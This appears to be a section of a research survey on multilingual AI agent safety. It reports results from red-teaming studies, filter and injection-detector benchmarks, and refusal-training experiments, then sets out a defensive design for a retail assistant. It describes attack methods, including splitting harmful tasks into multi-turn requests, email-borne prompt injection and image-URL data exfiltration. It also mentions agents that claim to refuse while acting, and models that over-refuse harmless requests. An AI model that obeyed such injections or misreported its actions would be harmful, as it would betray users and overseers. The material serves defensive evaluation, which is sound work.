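*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would carry out harmful tasks for a malicious user, whereas LinguaGuardBench tests guards on actions that an agent has already proposed. Its automated test, STING, used 44 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test set, in four versions each, for a total of 176 prompts. One model planned each attempt as a series of smaller requests, another held the conversation, and two judges tracked refusals and progress. STING tried up to ten plans per prompt, with up to ten turns per plan.

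The team tested three models in seven languages and counted an attack as successful if the agent completed every stage of at least one plan. The AgentHarm score measures how much of the harmful task the agent carried out with its tools. The table gives the success rate first and the AgentHarm score second.

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.2% / 72.6 | 44.3% / 33.8 | 59.7% / 50.9 |
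| Chinese | 85.2% / 75.1 | 46.6% / 31.8 | 60.2% / 51.0 |
| French | 89.2% / 72.0 | 50.6% / 37.6 | 64.2% / 50.6 |
| Ukrainian | 84.7% / 75.0 | 50.6% / 37.0 | 65.9% / 51.8 |
| Hindi | 83.0% / 77.6 | 52.8% / 39.8 | 65.3% / 53.2 |
| Urdu | 88.6% / 76.4 | 46.6% / 36.5 | 68.8% / 53.1 |
| Telugu | 80.1% / 74.1 | 49.4% / 40.5 | 61.4% / 51.2 |

Talokar and colleagues conclude that attacks are not consistently more successful in languages with fewer resources. Their results support this, since attacks on Qwen3-Next succeeded least often in Telugu, and attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded only slightly more often in Telugu than in English. But attacks on both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded least often in English, so language may still matter even though its effect does not follow the amount of available text.

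To test this, the team estimated how likely each new plan was to succeed if the earlier ones had failed. For Gemini 3 Flash, this likelihood was significantly higher in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English. For Qwen3-Next, it was significantly lower in Hindi and Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no statistically significant differences.

Scores on harmless tasks were similar across languages (for Qwen3-Next, 79.2 in English and 76.2 in Telugu), so a weaker ability to use tools outside English is unlikely to have hidden a weakness in the safeguards. Lower-quality attack messages could still have hidden one. Qwen3-Next wrote all the attacker's messages, and by an automatic measure, its Telugu messages were the least similar in meaning to the English ones. A more fluent attacker might have succeeded more often in Telugu.

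The success rate against GPT-5.1 rises to 77.3% if an attack needs to succeed in only one of the seven languages. The team did not run seven rounds in English for comparison, so the figure does not show how much an attacker gains by switching languages.

Other research points to a larger effect of language. Talokar and colleagues report that on MAPS, an earlier test set, agents performed worse and were less secure in languages other than English.

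The team also tested a safety instruction in the system prompt, telling the agent to refuse if a request or the wider conversation revealed a harmful plan in any language. It reduced Qwen3-Next's AgentHarm score by 33% to 41% in all seven languages, but also lowered its performance on harmless tasks by about 6%. The effect of an OpenAI moderation filter varied more by language. It reduced the score by 12.5% in English but only 2.4% in Telugu.

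### When translation breaks the test

Translating a test for an agent involves adapting its data and grader as well as its prompts. Suppose a user asks for a product by its Chinese name, but the shop's database still lists it in English. The search fails, and the agent may fail the task even though it understood the request. An automatic grader may also reject a correct Chinese answer because it is looking for an English word.

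Kuang and colleagues measured how often such errors occur by adapting 40 agent tasks into Chinese in several ways. When they translated each piece of text independently, names or references no longer matched in eight tasks. Reusing the same translation for each shared name reduced the number to three. Further automated checks and human review reduced it to one, but the full process used more than three times as many tokens as independent translation. Languages with poorer machine translation may have more errors than Chinese.

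The full test set, BabelArena, contains 699 tasks in 23 languages and measures ability rather than safety. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 51.3% of tasks in high-resource languages and 44.8% in low-resource ones, and the other four models also did worse in low-resource languages. In a sample of failures on one set of tasks, agents made mistakes with tools or got stuck in unproductive loops more often in Thai and Tamil than in English and Chinese. As with chatbots, such failures can make a weak agent look safe.

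Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) encountered both problems in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, a report on the third joint test by the network of government AI institutes. The test covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in English and eight other languages. Some translations changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, which sometimes caused the tool to fail.

Native speakers or fluent experts judged two agents on 156 tasks per language. Depending on the language, the larger, closed model passed about 33% to 57% of the tasks, and the smaller, open one passed 14% to 35%. The agents did slightly better in English overall, but this came from the larger model. For the smaller one, Seah and colleagues found no advantage for English and no consistent ranking of languages across the types of risk.

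The pass rates do not translate directly into rates of harm. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using a tool incorrectly, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed because of problems in carrying them out. The test was also small, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. For example, if a model passes 40% of 156 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 48%.

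Human review was especially important in the less-resourced languages. The two LLM judges' verdicts differed from the human verdicts in 15% to 41% of cases, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than the human annotators, but both were stricter in Mandarin. In some cases, an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The human annotators counted this as a failure, but the judges sometimes counted it as a pass because the agent had not finished the task.

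## Filters and safety training for many languages

An operator can extend protection to more languages by translating each message into English for an English filter, or by using a filter trained on many languages. A developer can also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests in more languages. Translation is the quickest to add, but it may lose the harmful meaning that the filter needs to detect. The other two methods often reject harmless requests instead.

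### What English-centred filters miss

In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse safety filters perform in nine Southeast Asian languages than in English. They assembled 266,444 safe, unsafe and jailbreak prompts across these languages and English, and recorded what share of the unsafe ones each filter caught. OpenAI's moderation filter caught 60% in English but only 29% in the other languages. LlamaGuard, which Meta had trained mainly on English, caught 59% in English and 50% in the others.

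In English, OpenAI's filter caught 60% of unsafe prompts and LlamaGuard caught 59%, so better language coverage alone would not have made either filter adequate on this test. On multilingual jailbreak prompts, they caught 22% and 41%. Shan and colleagues compare these rates with the English ones, which were measured on prompts without jailbreak text, so some of the drop may come from the jailbreak text rather than the language.

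### Translating into English first

An English filter can check messages in other languages if software first detects the language and translates the message into English. If the filter finds no harm, the model receives the original message. The operator needs no new training data, but translation delays every message, and private text may go to an outside service.

The results from Shan and colleagues give a rough estimate of when translating messages before filtering them is worthwhile. Suppose that the filter catches well-translated requests as often as English ones, and misses every request whose harmful meaning is lost in translation. With OpenAI's filter, translating first would then catch more harmful requests than filtering the original text if the harmful meaning survived in more than 48% of translations (29 ÷ 60). With LlamaGuard, it would have to survive in more than 85% (50 ÷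 59). Translation therefore helps most when the filter works poorly in the original language. An operator could measure the benefit directly by running one filter on the same messages with and without translation.

Translation typically fails by making a harmful text look harmless. The Bengali test prompt that turned hot-wiring a car into warming one shows the same error in the other direction, from English. *MIPIAD* (Muhtadi and Tazwar, 2026) warns that translation can also weaken the signs of a prompt injection. Bai, He and colleagues (2026) translated the training data for *SingGuard*, a filter from the Chinese company Ant Group, and rechecked every example in case translation had weakened its harmful intent.

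*How I Aligned Your Model* points out that a general-purpose language model with strong refusal training is likely to refuse to translate a harmful prompt, which can make it a poor choice for translation. A dedicated translation program mostly avoids this problem. Romanised and mixed-language messages are difficult for both, because either may misidentify the language.

Translating a prompt for the filter but giving the model the original also breaks the web security rule that an application should pass on exactly what it has checked. The operator could follow the rule by giving the model the translation too, but then every translation error would affect honest users' answers. Filtering the model's answers also requires translating them into English, which can change the verdict, as it did for a Claude model's answers in Yoruba.

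### Adapting a model into a multilingual filter

A filter that reads the original text needs no translator. Shan and colleagues made one, also named SEALGuard, from SeaLLM, a language model for Southeast Asian languages. They gave SeaLLM a list of harm categories and trained it to begin its answer with "safe" or "unsafe". To save computing power, they used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the model's original weights W unchanged and learns two much smaller matrices, A and B:

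W_new = W + AB

A square weight matrix in SeaLLM has 3,584 rows and columns, or about 12.8 million numbers. If A and B have a rank (their shorter side) of 16, together they contain about 115,000 numbers, less than 1% as many.

The adaptation raised SeaLLM's F1 score as a filter from 26% to 98%. Without examples of the task, general knowledge of a language was evidently not enough to make it a good filter. The finished filter caught 97% of unsafe and jailbreak prompts, but these came from the team's own collection, and new attacks may look less like the training examples.

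The main requirement is therefore labelled examples, both harmless and harmful, in every language. Running the filter also takes time. SingGuard averaged 0.43 seconds per item in its fast mode and 7.28 seconds when it wrote out its reasoning first.

### Harmless examples in every language

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a filter from the company Astroware AI, warns against treating a foreign language or script as a kind of attack when building the training data. If a developer has 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts in English and translates 5,000 of the harmful ones into Amharic to improve coverage, every Amharic prompt in the training data will be harmful.

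Training adjusts the filter in whatever way reduces its errors. Because every Amharic example in the training data is labeled harmful, the filter can label them all correctly by recognizing the script, without learning what the sentences mean. It would then block an Amharic speaker who asks about a late parcel. A test of only harmful Amharic prompts would not reveal the problem, because the filter would get a perfect score.

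If the developer adds 5,000 harmless Amharic prompts, half of the Amharic examples are harmless and the script no longer indicates harm. The harmful and harmless prompts also need to be similar in other ways. If the harmful prompts were all machine translations and the harmless ones all came from native speakers, the filter could learn to recognise translated text instead of harm.

HaloGuard's developers spread harmful and harmless examples across 46 languages. For each subcategory of harmful request, they generated harmless requests with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different purpose. This should keep the filter from relying on alarming words, a risk in English too. On average across seven test sets, the smaller of HaloGuard's two versions blocked 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones.

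### The same filters on two multilingual test sets

Bai and colleagues compared filters on user prompts from two multilingual collections, PolyGuardPrompts and RTP-LX. Several filters did far worse on RTP-LX, which consists of toxic text. Qwen3Guard's F1 score in its loose setting fell from 0.84 to 0.52, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 0.72 to 0.45.

The published accuracy, precision and recall together imply the share of harmless prompts each filter blocks, which F1 does not show. The table lists the share of unsafe prompts each filter caught, then the share of harmless prompts it blocked.

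| Filter | PolyGuardPrompts | RTP-LX |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 75% / 3% | 35% / 3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 87% / 9% | 83% / 29% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58% / 2% | 29% / 4% |
| WildGuard | 64% / 2% | 39% / 3% |
| Granite Guardian | 79% / 15% | 93% / 61% |
| SingGuard 8B | 89% / 10% | 86% / 19% |

The difference between the two Qwen3Guard rows suggests that language is not the main cause of the drop. The filter's language ability is the same in both settings, but the strict setting presumably also blocks content rated controversial, which would include much rude or hateful text. The strict setting caught nearly as many unsafe prompts in RTP-LX as in the other collection. Whether a toxic sentence allowed by the loose setting counts as a miss therefore depends partly on what the operator wants to block. The comparison has no separate scores for each language, so it cannot show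 in which languages the filters are weakest.

Granite Guardian's F1 score rose from 0.80 to 0.88, but it blocked about 61% of the harmless prompts in RTP-LX. The published rates imply that three quarters of all prompts in RTP-LX are unsafe, so a filter that blocked every prompt would have an F1 score of 0.86. About 95% of the answers in RTP-LX are unsafe, so blocking all of them would score 0.97, the same as Granite Guardian, which scored highest on that test. An operator whose users mostly send harmless messages would learn more from the share of harmless messages a filter blocks than from its F1 score.

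SingGuard also lets operators write their own rules, which could help with local laws and customs. In a test where a new rule prohibited previously allowed content, it detected 57% of the violations when it reasoned before answering, compared with 38% for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B. Both rates are low for an operator who has to enforce such a rule.

### Detecting injections in English and Bangla

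Text carrying an indirect injection may contain nothing harmful except an instruction in the wrong place. Muhtadi and Tazwar built a detector for English and Bangla that combines a small language model with a count of telltale character sequences. They translated English attack templates and documents into Bangla with NLLB-200. They tested the detector on kinds of attack absent from its training data.

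The detector flagged 89% of the injections and, according to the published rates, about 11% of the clean texts. The language model alone flagged 98% of the injections but also more than half of the clean texts. The attacks came from machine-translated templates, so some of the detector's success may depend on traces of machine translation that a Bangla-speaking attacker would not leave.

Detection prevented only some of the attacks. When the detector flagged a text, the system added a security notice to the model's instructions but left the injection in place. Across seven models, the average attack success rate fell from 31.1% to 21.2% in English and from 26.0% to 20.2% in Bangla. Removing the flagged text would probably prevent more attacks, but with an 11% false alarm rate, it would also remove many clean documents.

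The benefit was sometimes very uneven across languages. For Qwen3.5-9B, the attack success rate fell by 30 percentage points in English but only 12 in Bangla. The model also became less useful under attack. The share of cases in which it both resisted the injection and completed the user's task fell from 19% to 2%.

Equal scores in two languages can also be misleading. An English-only detector in the same comparison scored 0.998 out of 1 for parity between English and Bangla because it flagged every text in both. A filter may also be able to process a language without having been tested in it. NLLB-200 can translate more than 200 languages and the detector's language model accepts text in any script, but Muhtadi and Tazwar tested only two languages and say others need separate evaluation.

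### Building refusal training from templates

A developer who trains the model to refuse does not depend on a filter to recognise the attack, but needs access to the model's weights and suitable examples in each language. *How I Aligned Your Model*, by a team at ETH Zurich, describes a way to generate such examples without giving a translator harmful text.

A language model first replaces the words that make a request harmful with a labelled slot. In a question about getting into a neighbour's flat without a key, for instance, "a neighbour's flat" becomes "[property]". The model translates this template and fills the slot directly in the new language. Using "a neighbour's flat" restores the harmful request, while using "my own garden shed" makes a harmless one with nearly the same wording. For a third version, the model fills the slot from a list of local people, groups, events and institutions.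 LLM judges check the results of each stage.

The researchers turned 2,500 harmful English prompts into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. They kept every version of 500 of the original prompts out of training, so the model could not train on one version of a prompt and be tested on another. They also turned a separate set of 200 HarmBench requests into 216,486 test prompts in 60 languages, 16 of which were not in the training data.

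For the training collection, the judges accepted only 52% of the harmless candidates and decided that local names would fit only 28% of the templates. When safety experts who spoke the languages reviewed a sample, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Some refusals counted as unnecessary in the following results may therefore be reasonable caution.

### Large differences between open models

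The researchers first used the HarmBench prompts to test existing models. The first three columns show how often each model gave unsafe answers to the English originals, the translated prompts and the versions with local names. The last column shows how many harmless requests each model refused.

| Model | English originals | Translated | With local names | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
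| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |

An operator who tested only in English would rate Olmo as highly as GPT-OSS and miss that Olmo gave unsafe answers to about one in seven translated prompts. GPT-OSS was safe in every language but refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. Qwen3.5 did well on both safety and refusals here, but it refused 17% of the harmless requests in the other test collection. Larger models were not always safer, since the larger Apertus model did slightly worse than the smaller one on translated prompts.

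The English column is based on only 200 requests per model, so small differences from it mean little. For Apertus 8B, the English rate has a 95% confidence interval of 5.0% to 12.5%, which includes the model's rate on translated prompts. The translated prompts also have new words in their slots, so they differ from the English prompts in more than language.

The prompts with local names may help explain why some of the experiments described earlier found that cultural adaptation made attacks more successful, while one found the reverse. In a paired comparison, local names lowered the success rate for most of the models. In 12 languages, the researchers then changed only the words in the slots. With local terms instead of general ones, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.2% to 13.1% for Apertus 8B and fell from 14.0% to 13.3% for Olmo. Both versions were about equally specific, so these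 small differences fit the view that added detail, rather than local content, explains much of the increase in other experiments.

The researchers argue that local names are still valuable because they expose different failures. About 45% of the failures that occurred with only one kind of wording occurred only with local names. But we would expect about 50% even if the two kinds were interchangeable, since any change of wording makes some requests succeed and others fail. Comparing two sets of general terms would show how much of the difference is due to culture.

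### Effects of the training

The training had two stages. In the first, fine-tuning, models learned from sample refusals and helpful answers, mixed with much more ordinary instruction data. In the second, preference training, they learned from pairs of answers, mostly their own, with one better than the other. For Apertus, 91% of these pairs concerned harmless requests, so this stage mainly taught the model to stop refusing them.

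The table gives results before training, after fine-tuning and after preference training. The maths column is the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% / 3.0% / 1.4% | 10.3% / 13.4% / 6.3% | 63.3 / 50.3 / 51.4 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% / 3.0% / 1.3% | 23.2% / 13.5% / 6.0% | 80.2 / 72.8 / 72.4 |
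| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% / 1.7% / 2.0% | 4.5% / 14.1% / 5.3% | 84.0 / 67.9 / 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% / 4.3% / 2.9% | 2.7% / 28.4% / 19.8% | 83.0 / 75.6 / 76.2 |

Unsafe answers became much rarer in the three models that had given them often. *How I Aligned Your Model* uses an LLM judge that was stricter than two others, but results from the other two also showed that the full training had reduced unsafe answers in Apertus 8B and Llama. All four models lost between 7 and 16 points in maths. The researchers suggest the quality of the general instruction data may be partly responsible, in which case better data could reduce the loss.

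Training increased Olmo's refusals of harmless requests almost entirely in languages other than English. Its refusal rate stayed at about 10% in English but rose from 2.7% to 19.8% in other languages, so a developer who checked for unnecessary refusals only in English would have missed the increase. Many of the refusals that fine-tuning added in the models were partial or hedged answers rather than flat refusals, but these can still leave the user without help.

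The team also compared its Llama model with earlier versions that other researchers had trained for multilingual safety. On MultiJail, the original Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 3.3% of the non-English requests, and the team's version did so for 0.9%. One earlier version, RefusEU, gave almost no unsafe answers. MultiJail contains only harmful requests, so this comparison cannot show whether RefusEU also refuses too many harmless ones.

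### Languages absent from the training data

Refusal training carried over surprisingly well to the 16 languages it did not include. After both stages, Apertus 8B's rate of unsafe answers to translated prompts fell from 10.2% to 1.1% in the trained languages and from 11.0% to 2.3% in the others. Llama's rate fell from 16.0% in both groups to 2.0% in the trained languages and 2.1% in the others.

Some of the 16 languages have close relatives in the training data, such as Croatian and Serbian for Bosnian, or Spanish and Portuguese for Galician. This cannot fully explain the improvement, because Apertus also improved in Basque (from 13.7% to 1.7%) and Georgian (from 13.7% to 1.3%), which have no close relatives there.

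Apertus improved much less than average in Zulu, where its rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%, and in Hausa, where it fell from 11.1% to 6.9%. The other 14 languages averaged 1.4%. Llama's highest remaining rate was also in Zulu, at 6.4%.

Including a language in the training data did not always help either. The data included Amharic, but Olmo's rate of unsafe answers in that language rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Olmo's Amharic may have been too weak at first for it to give harmful help, and the new data may have improved its Amharic more than its refusals.

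## Protecting an application that serves several languages

An online retailer might have customers in the United States, Mexico, India and Kenya, and an assistant that serves them in English, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. Many of the Hindi speakers type in Latin letters. The assistant looks up orders, reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. No existing filter or model resists every attack in all four languages, so the retailer needs a design in which a successful attack does little damage.

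The 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks advises designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's boundary between instructions and data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares a model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. He therefore recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and suggests not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

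### Which languages reach the model

The retailer advertises four languages, but the assistant will receive more than that.

| Text | Who writes it | Languages to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | Customers | The four languages, romanised Hindi and mixtures |
| Emails and attachments | Anyone who has the address | Any |
| Product descriptions | Suppliers | English, Chinese and others |
| Delivery notes | Couriers | Local languages |
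| Policies, tool names and tool results | The retailer and its software | Mostly English |

Removing Swahili from the chat menu would therefore not keep Swahili out of the inbox.

Developers' documentation often doesn't make clear which of these languages a model handles well. In the joint agent test by Seah and colleagues, the developer of the larger model claimed multilingual abilities without naming any languages. The developer of the smaller one supported only three of the nine test languages (English, French and Hindi). One of the two LLM judges officially supported only English.

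### Matching controls to failures

The next step is to list what could go wrong and choose a control for each failure.

| Failure | Control | Does it depend on language? |
|---|---|---|
| An email gets the assistant to issue a refund | The step that reads email has no refund tool | No |
| A customer talks the assistant into repeated refunds | Ceilings in the refund software | No |
| The assistant reveals another customer's address | Database access only to the logged-in customer's records | No |
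| The assistant misreads a request and refunds the wrong order | Confirmation with details from the order record | Slightly |
| A document imitates a message from the operator | Normalisation and disabled role markers | Partly |
| The assistant gives dangerous advice about a product | Refusal training and an output filter | Yes |
| A filter blocks an honest message in romanised Hindi | Tests with harmless messages, and a route to staff | Yes |

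No single control covers the whole list. For example, a limit on refunds does not prevent a leak of addresses, and a better Swahili filter does not help a customer whose order number the assistant misread.

### Limits that do not depend on the text

**Permissions.** David C recommends that a model have only the privileges of the person whose text it is processing, a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who emails the retailer cannot issue refunds, so the model should not be able to issue them while it processes the stranger's email.

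The retailer can still handle refund requests by email if it splits the work. One model reads the message and fills in a form with an order number, an item number and a reason from a fixed list. Ordinary code checks that the order belongs to the sender, who has to log in because anyone can forge an email address. The refund software receives only the form. An injection could still put a false reason in the form, but any dishonest customer could do that too. The form must not have a free-text field that a later model reads, because an injection could reach that model through it. Complaints that don't fit the form go to staff.

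Tools can often do more than their task requires. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a security vendor's summary of the 2026 list, gives the example of an extension that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send messages from it.

**Ceilings.** Suppose that the refund software allows automatic refunds of up to $40 per customer in any thirty days, and $2,000 a day for all customers together. The most an attacker can take in a day is then:

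maximum daily loss = min(number of accounts × customer ceiling, daily ceiling)

With 500 accounts, the customer ceiling alone would allow a loss of $20,000, but the daily ceiling reduces it to $2,000. Once an attacker has used up the daily ceiling, though, honest customers have to wait for staff to approve their refunds.

When issuing a refund, the software should take the price from the order record, never from the conversation. A customer in Mexico who writes "$500" probably means pesos, and Indian customers may write a hundred thousand as 1,00,000. A refund tool that accepts only an order and an item keeps the model from misreading the amount and an attacker from inflating it.

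**Confirmations.** Before a small refund, the customer sees a page with the item and price from the order record, in wording a translator has prepared for each language. This catches misunderstandings but not dishonest customers. Larger refunds need an employee's approval. The joint guidance from national cyber agencies recommends human approval where errors could have serious consequences, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the guidance gives sending data out of a network as one example.

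Human approval depends more on language than a refund ceiling does. An employee who cannot read Swahili may rely on the assistant's English summary, which the attacker's text may have influenced. The approval page should therefore show the order, the delivery status and earlier refunds, along with a translation from a separate program. Employees may also approve requests out of habit, especially if they see hundreds a day. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes excessive human trust as the last step in a chain of failures that starts when an attacker redirects an agent.

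To avoid leaking customer data, the assistant should send email only to the address on the customer's account, and its answers should not load images or other content from outside sites. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that the new list covers programs that load such content automatically, which can leak data. For example, an injection might get the model to include an image whose web address contains a customer's details. When the customer's browser loads the image, it sends those details to the attacker's server. Code can remove every web address not on an approved list, whatever the language of the answer.

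### The evidence behind the official advice

OWASP ranked the risks in earlier editions of its list by a vote among practitioners. For 2026, it also collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to Invicti, the incident data determined a quarter of each risk's score and the vote determined the rest. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs, rose from sixth place to third, and both the vote and the incident data supported the higher ranking. This supports limiting what the assistant can do, but it cannot show how many incidents a refund ceiling would have prevented.

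Prompt injection stayed first in OWASP's top ten, although the incident count alone would have put it outside the list. OWASP says few successful attacks reach public databases because companies defend against them so hard. That may be true, but the count would also be low if such attacks were rare or went unnoticed.

National agencies give similar advice. In May, the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released joint guidance on agents with partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. One of its examples, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), resembles the retailer's inbox. An agent monitors a mailbox, and an attacker sends an email containing malicious prompts to make it download malware. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended granting minimum permissions, requiring human approval for sensitive actions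 and starting with lower-risk tasks. The retailer could therefore start with order lookups and add refunds later.

The case for these limits rests mainly on reasoning, and David C presents no test results for his. The reasoning is strongest for ceilings, because an ordinary software test can confirm that the refund tool rejects $41 when the limit is $40, and the result will be the same in every language. The benefit of human approval depends on how carefully people check, which only an experiment could show. Some experimental evidence supports restricting an agent's actions. Of the four defences in the AutoDojo tests, DRIFT, which holds the agent to a plan, let through the fewest adapted attacks. But holding an agent to a plan is a different kind of restriction from a refund ceiling, and the tasks were in English.

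### Tests that native speakers write

Limits in code do not prevent some failures, such as a wrong answer about a product or many small refunds, so the retailer still has to test the assistant in every language.

Translated tests help the retailer compare languages, but they miss situations that the English writers never thought of. An Indian writer might include a customer who paid cash on delivery. If the software sends refunds only to the original card, it can't refund this customer, and the assistant may ask for bank details in the chat. A Kenyan writer might include a dispute over a payment by mobile phone. Both tests could reveal a gap in the refund rules as well as a weakness in the model.

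The government institutes' agent test was a small start on this. Most of its tasks came from public English test sets, but the Kenyan participants wrote ten new ones about fraud, including phishing and impersonation.

The retailer should ask its writers for attacks and for harmless messages with similar wording, both spelled the way customers spell them. For Hindi, that means separate sets in Devanagari, the usual script, and in Latin letters. A second native speaker should check each test. The developers should not see all the tests, because they may tune the assistant to the ones they have seen.

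Native speakers should also review the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports that in the institutes' earlier test of chat models, the automated results looked fairly similar across languages, but people with expertise in the languages found errors in them. Some evidence therefore supports this advice, whereas the advice on approvals is still largely untested. Reviewers need to see the agent's tool calls as well as its answers, because an agent can tell the user that it has refused a request and carry it out anyway. Seah and colleagues had annotators check for such contradictions.

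### A release rule for each language

Suppose the retailer runs 300 attacks and 300 harmless requests in each language, counting romanised Hindi as a separate language. For each language, it allows at most 7 attacks to succeed and requires the assistant to complete at least 281 of the harmless requests. At those limits, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate lies just below 5%, and the interval for the completion rate lies just above 90%. The results below are invented.

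| Language | Successful attacks | Harmless requests completed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 295 | Pass |
| Spanish | 4 | 293 | Pass |
| Hindi, Devanagari | 6 | 290 | Pass |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 5 | 243 | Fail |
| Swahili | 17 | 288 | Fail |
| All together | 34 of 1,500 | 1,409 of 1,500 | |

Attacks succeed more than eight times as often in Swahili as in English, and the assistant fails almost one in five honest customers who write romanised Hindi. It would still pass both tests if the retailer applied the same percentage limits to the totals for all languages.

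The Swahili failure affects the whole application, because an attacker can write in Swahili even if most customers use English. Until the result improves, the retailer has to send all refunds to staff or reliably keep Swahili text away from the refund tool. The failure in romanised Hindi needs a different remedy, such as a less strict filter or a quick way to reach an employee. Launching only in Devanagari would not help much, since customers would keep typing in Latin letters.

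This test should count an attack as successful if the model attempts the injected action, even if the application's code blocks it. Otherwise the code's limits could hide the fact that a model obeys every injection. An agent should also fail a test if it ignores the injection but refuses the legitimate request that came with it. Seah and colleagues scored outright refusals this way, which prevents an agent from passing by refusing everything.

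A strict rule will sometimes reject a good system. If the true attack success rate in a language is 2%, more than 7 of 300 attacks will succeed about one time in four. At a true rate of 1%, that happens about one time in a hundred. The retailer should decide before testing how it will handle a narrow failure, for instance by running one larger test on new requests. If it repeats the test until the assistant passes, the rule loses its value.

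### What to log and when to retest

David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. He notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal one early. In the retailer's case, these might be repeated requests for refunds above the ceiling or for another customer's order.

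A multilingual application needs a few more details in each record:

- the original text, the normalised version and any translation
- the detected language and script, and how certain the detector was
- the verdict of every filter, and whether an employee later reversed it
- the versions of the model, the filter and the system prompt

Customers' messages contain personal information, so the retailer should restrict access to these logs and delete them after a set time.

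The retailer should track the share of blocked messages separately for each language. Suppose that romanised Hindi makes up 5% of messages and that a filter update raises the share of those messages that are blocked from 3% to 9%. If nothing else changes, the overall share rises only from 3% to 3.3%, which could easily pass for normal variation.

Any change to the model, a filter, the system prompt, the tools or the agent framework calls for a new test in every language, even if the change was meant for only one. A new supplier whose documents are in another language is also a reason to test. Results go out of date quickly, including those of official tests. The International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science first published its page on the agent test in July 2025, so the results are a poor guide to the models a retailer would choose in late 2026.

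### Refusing unsupported languages

The retailer could instead reject every message not written in one of its four supported languages. This would give attackers fewer languages to choose from and spare the retailer from testing dozens more. But it would also turn away a customer in India who writes only Tamil, and it would not stop attacks in Swahili, the weakest language in the invented test, because Swahili is one of the four.

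The restriction also depends on a language detector, and short or mixed-language messages are hard to identify. "Refund?" could come from a speaker of any of the four languages. "Order 4471 kab aayega?" ("when will order 4471 arrive?") mixes English and romanised Hindi, and a detector might mistake it for a third language.

Even a detector with a low error rate can reject more messages in supported languages than in unsupported ones. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 messages are in supported languages, and the detector wrongly rejects 2% of those and correctly rejects 90% of the other 100. It would then reject 198 messages that the assistant should have answered and 90 in unsupported languages. The wrongful rejections would probably be most common among people who write romanised Hindi, whom the assistant already serves worst.

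A milder option is to restrict what the assistant can do when the language is unsupported or uncertain. It could still give the opening hours or the status of the customer's own order, but it would pass refund requests to an employee. Customers could also choose their language in their account settings, which would help identify the language of short messages. An attacker could choose a false setting, so the setting should never unlock a tool. If the retailer rejects a message, it should reply with a fixed text in several widely spoken languages that explains how to reach a person.
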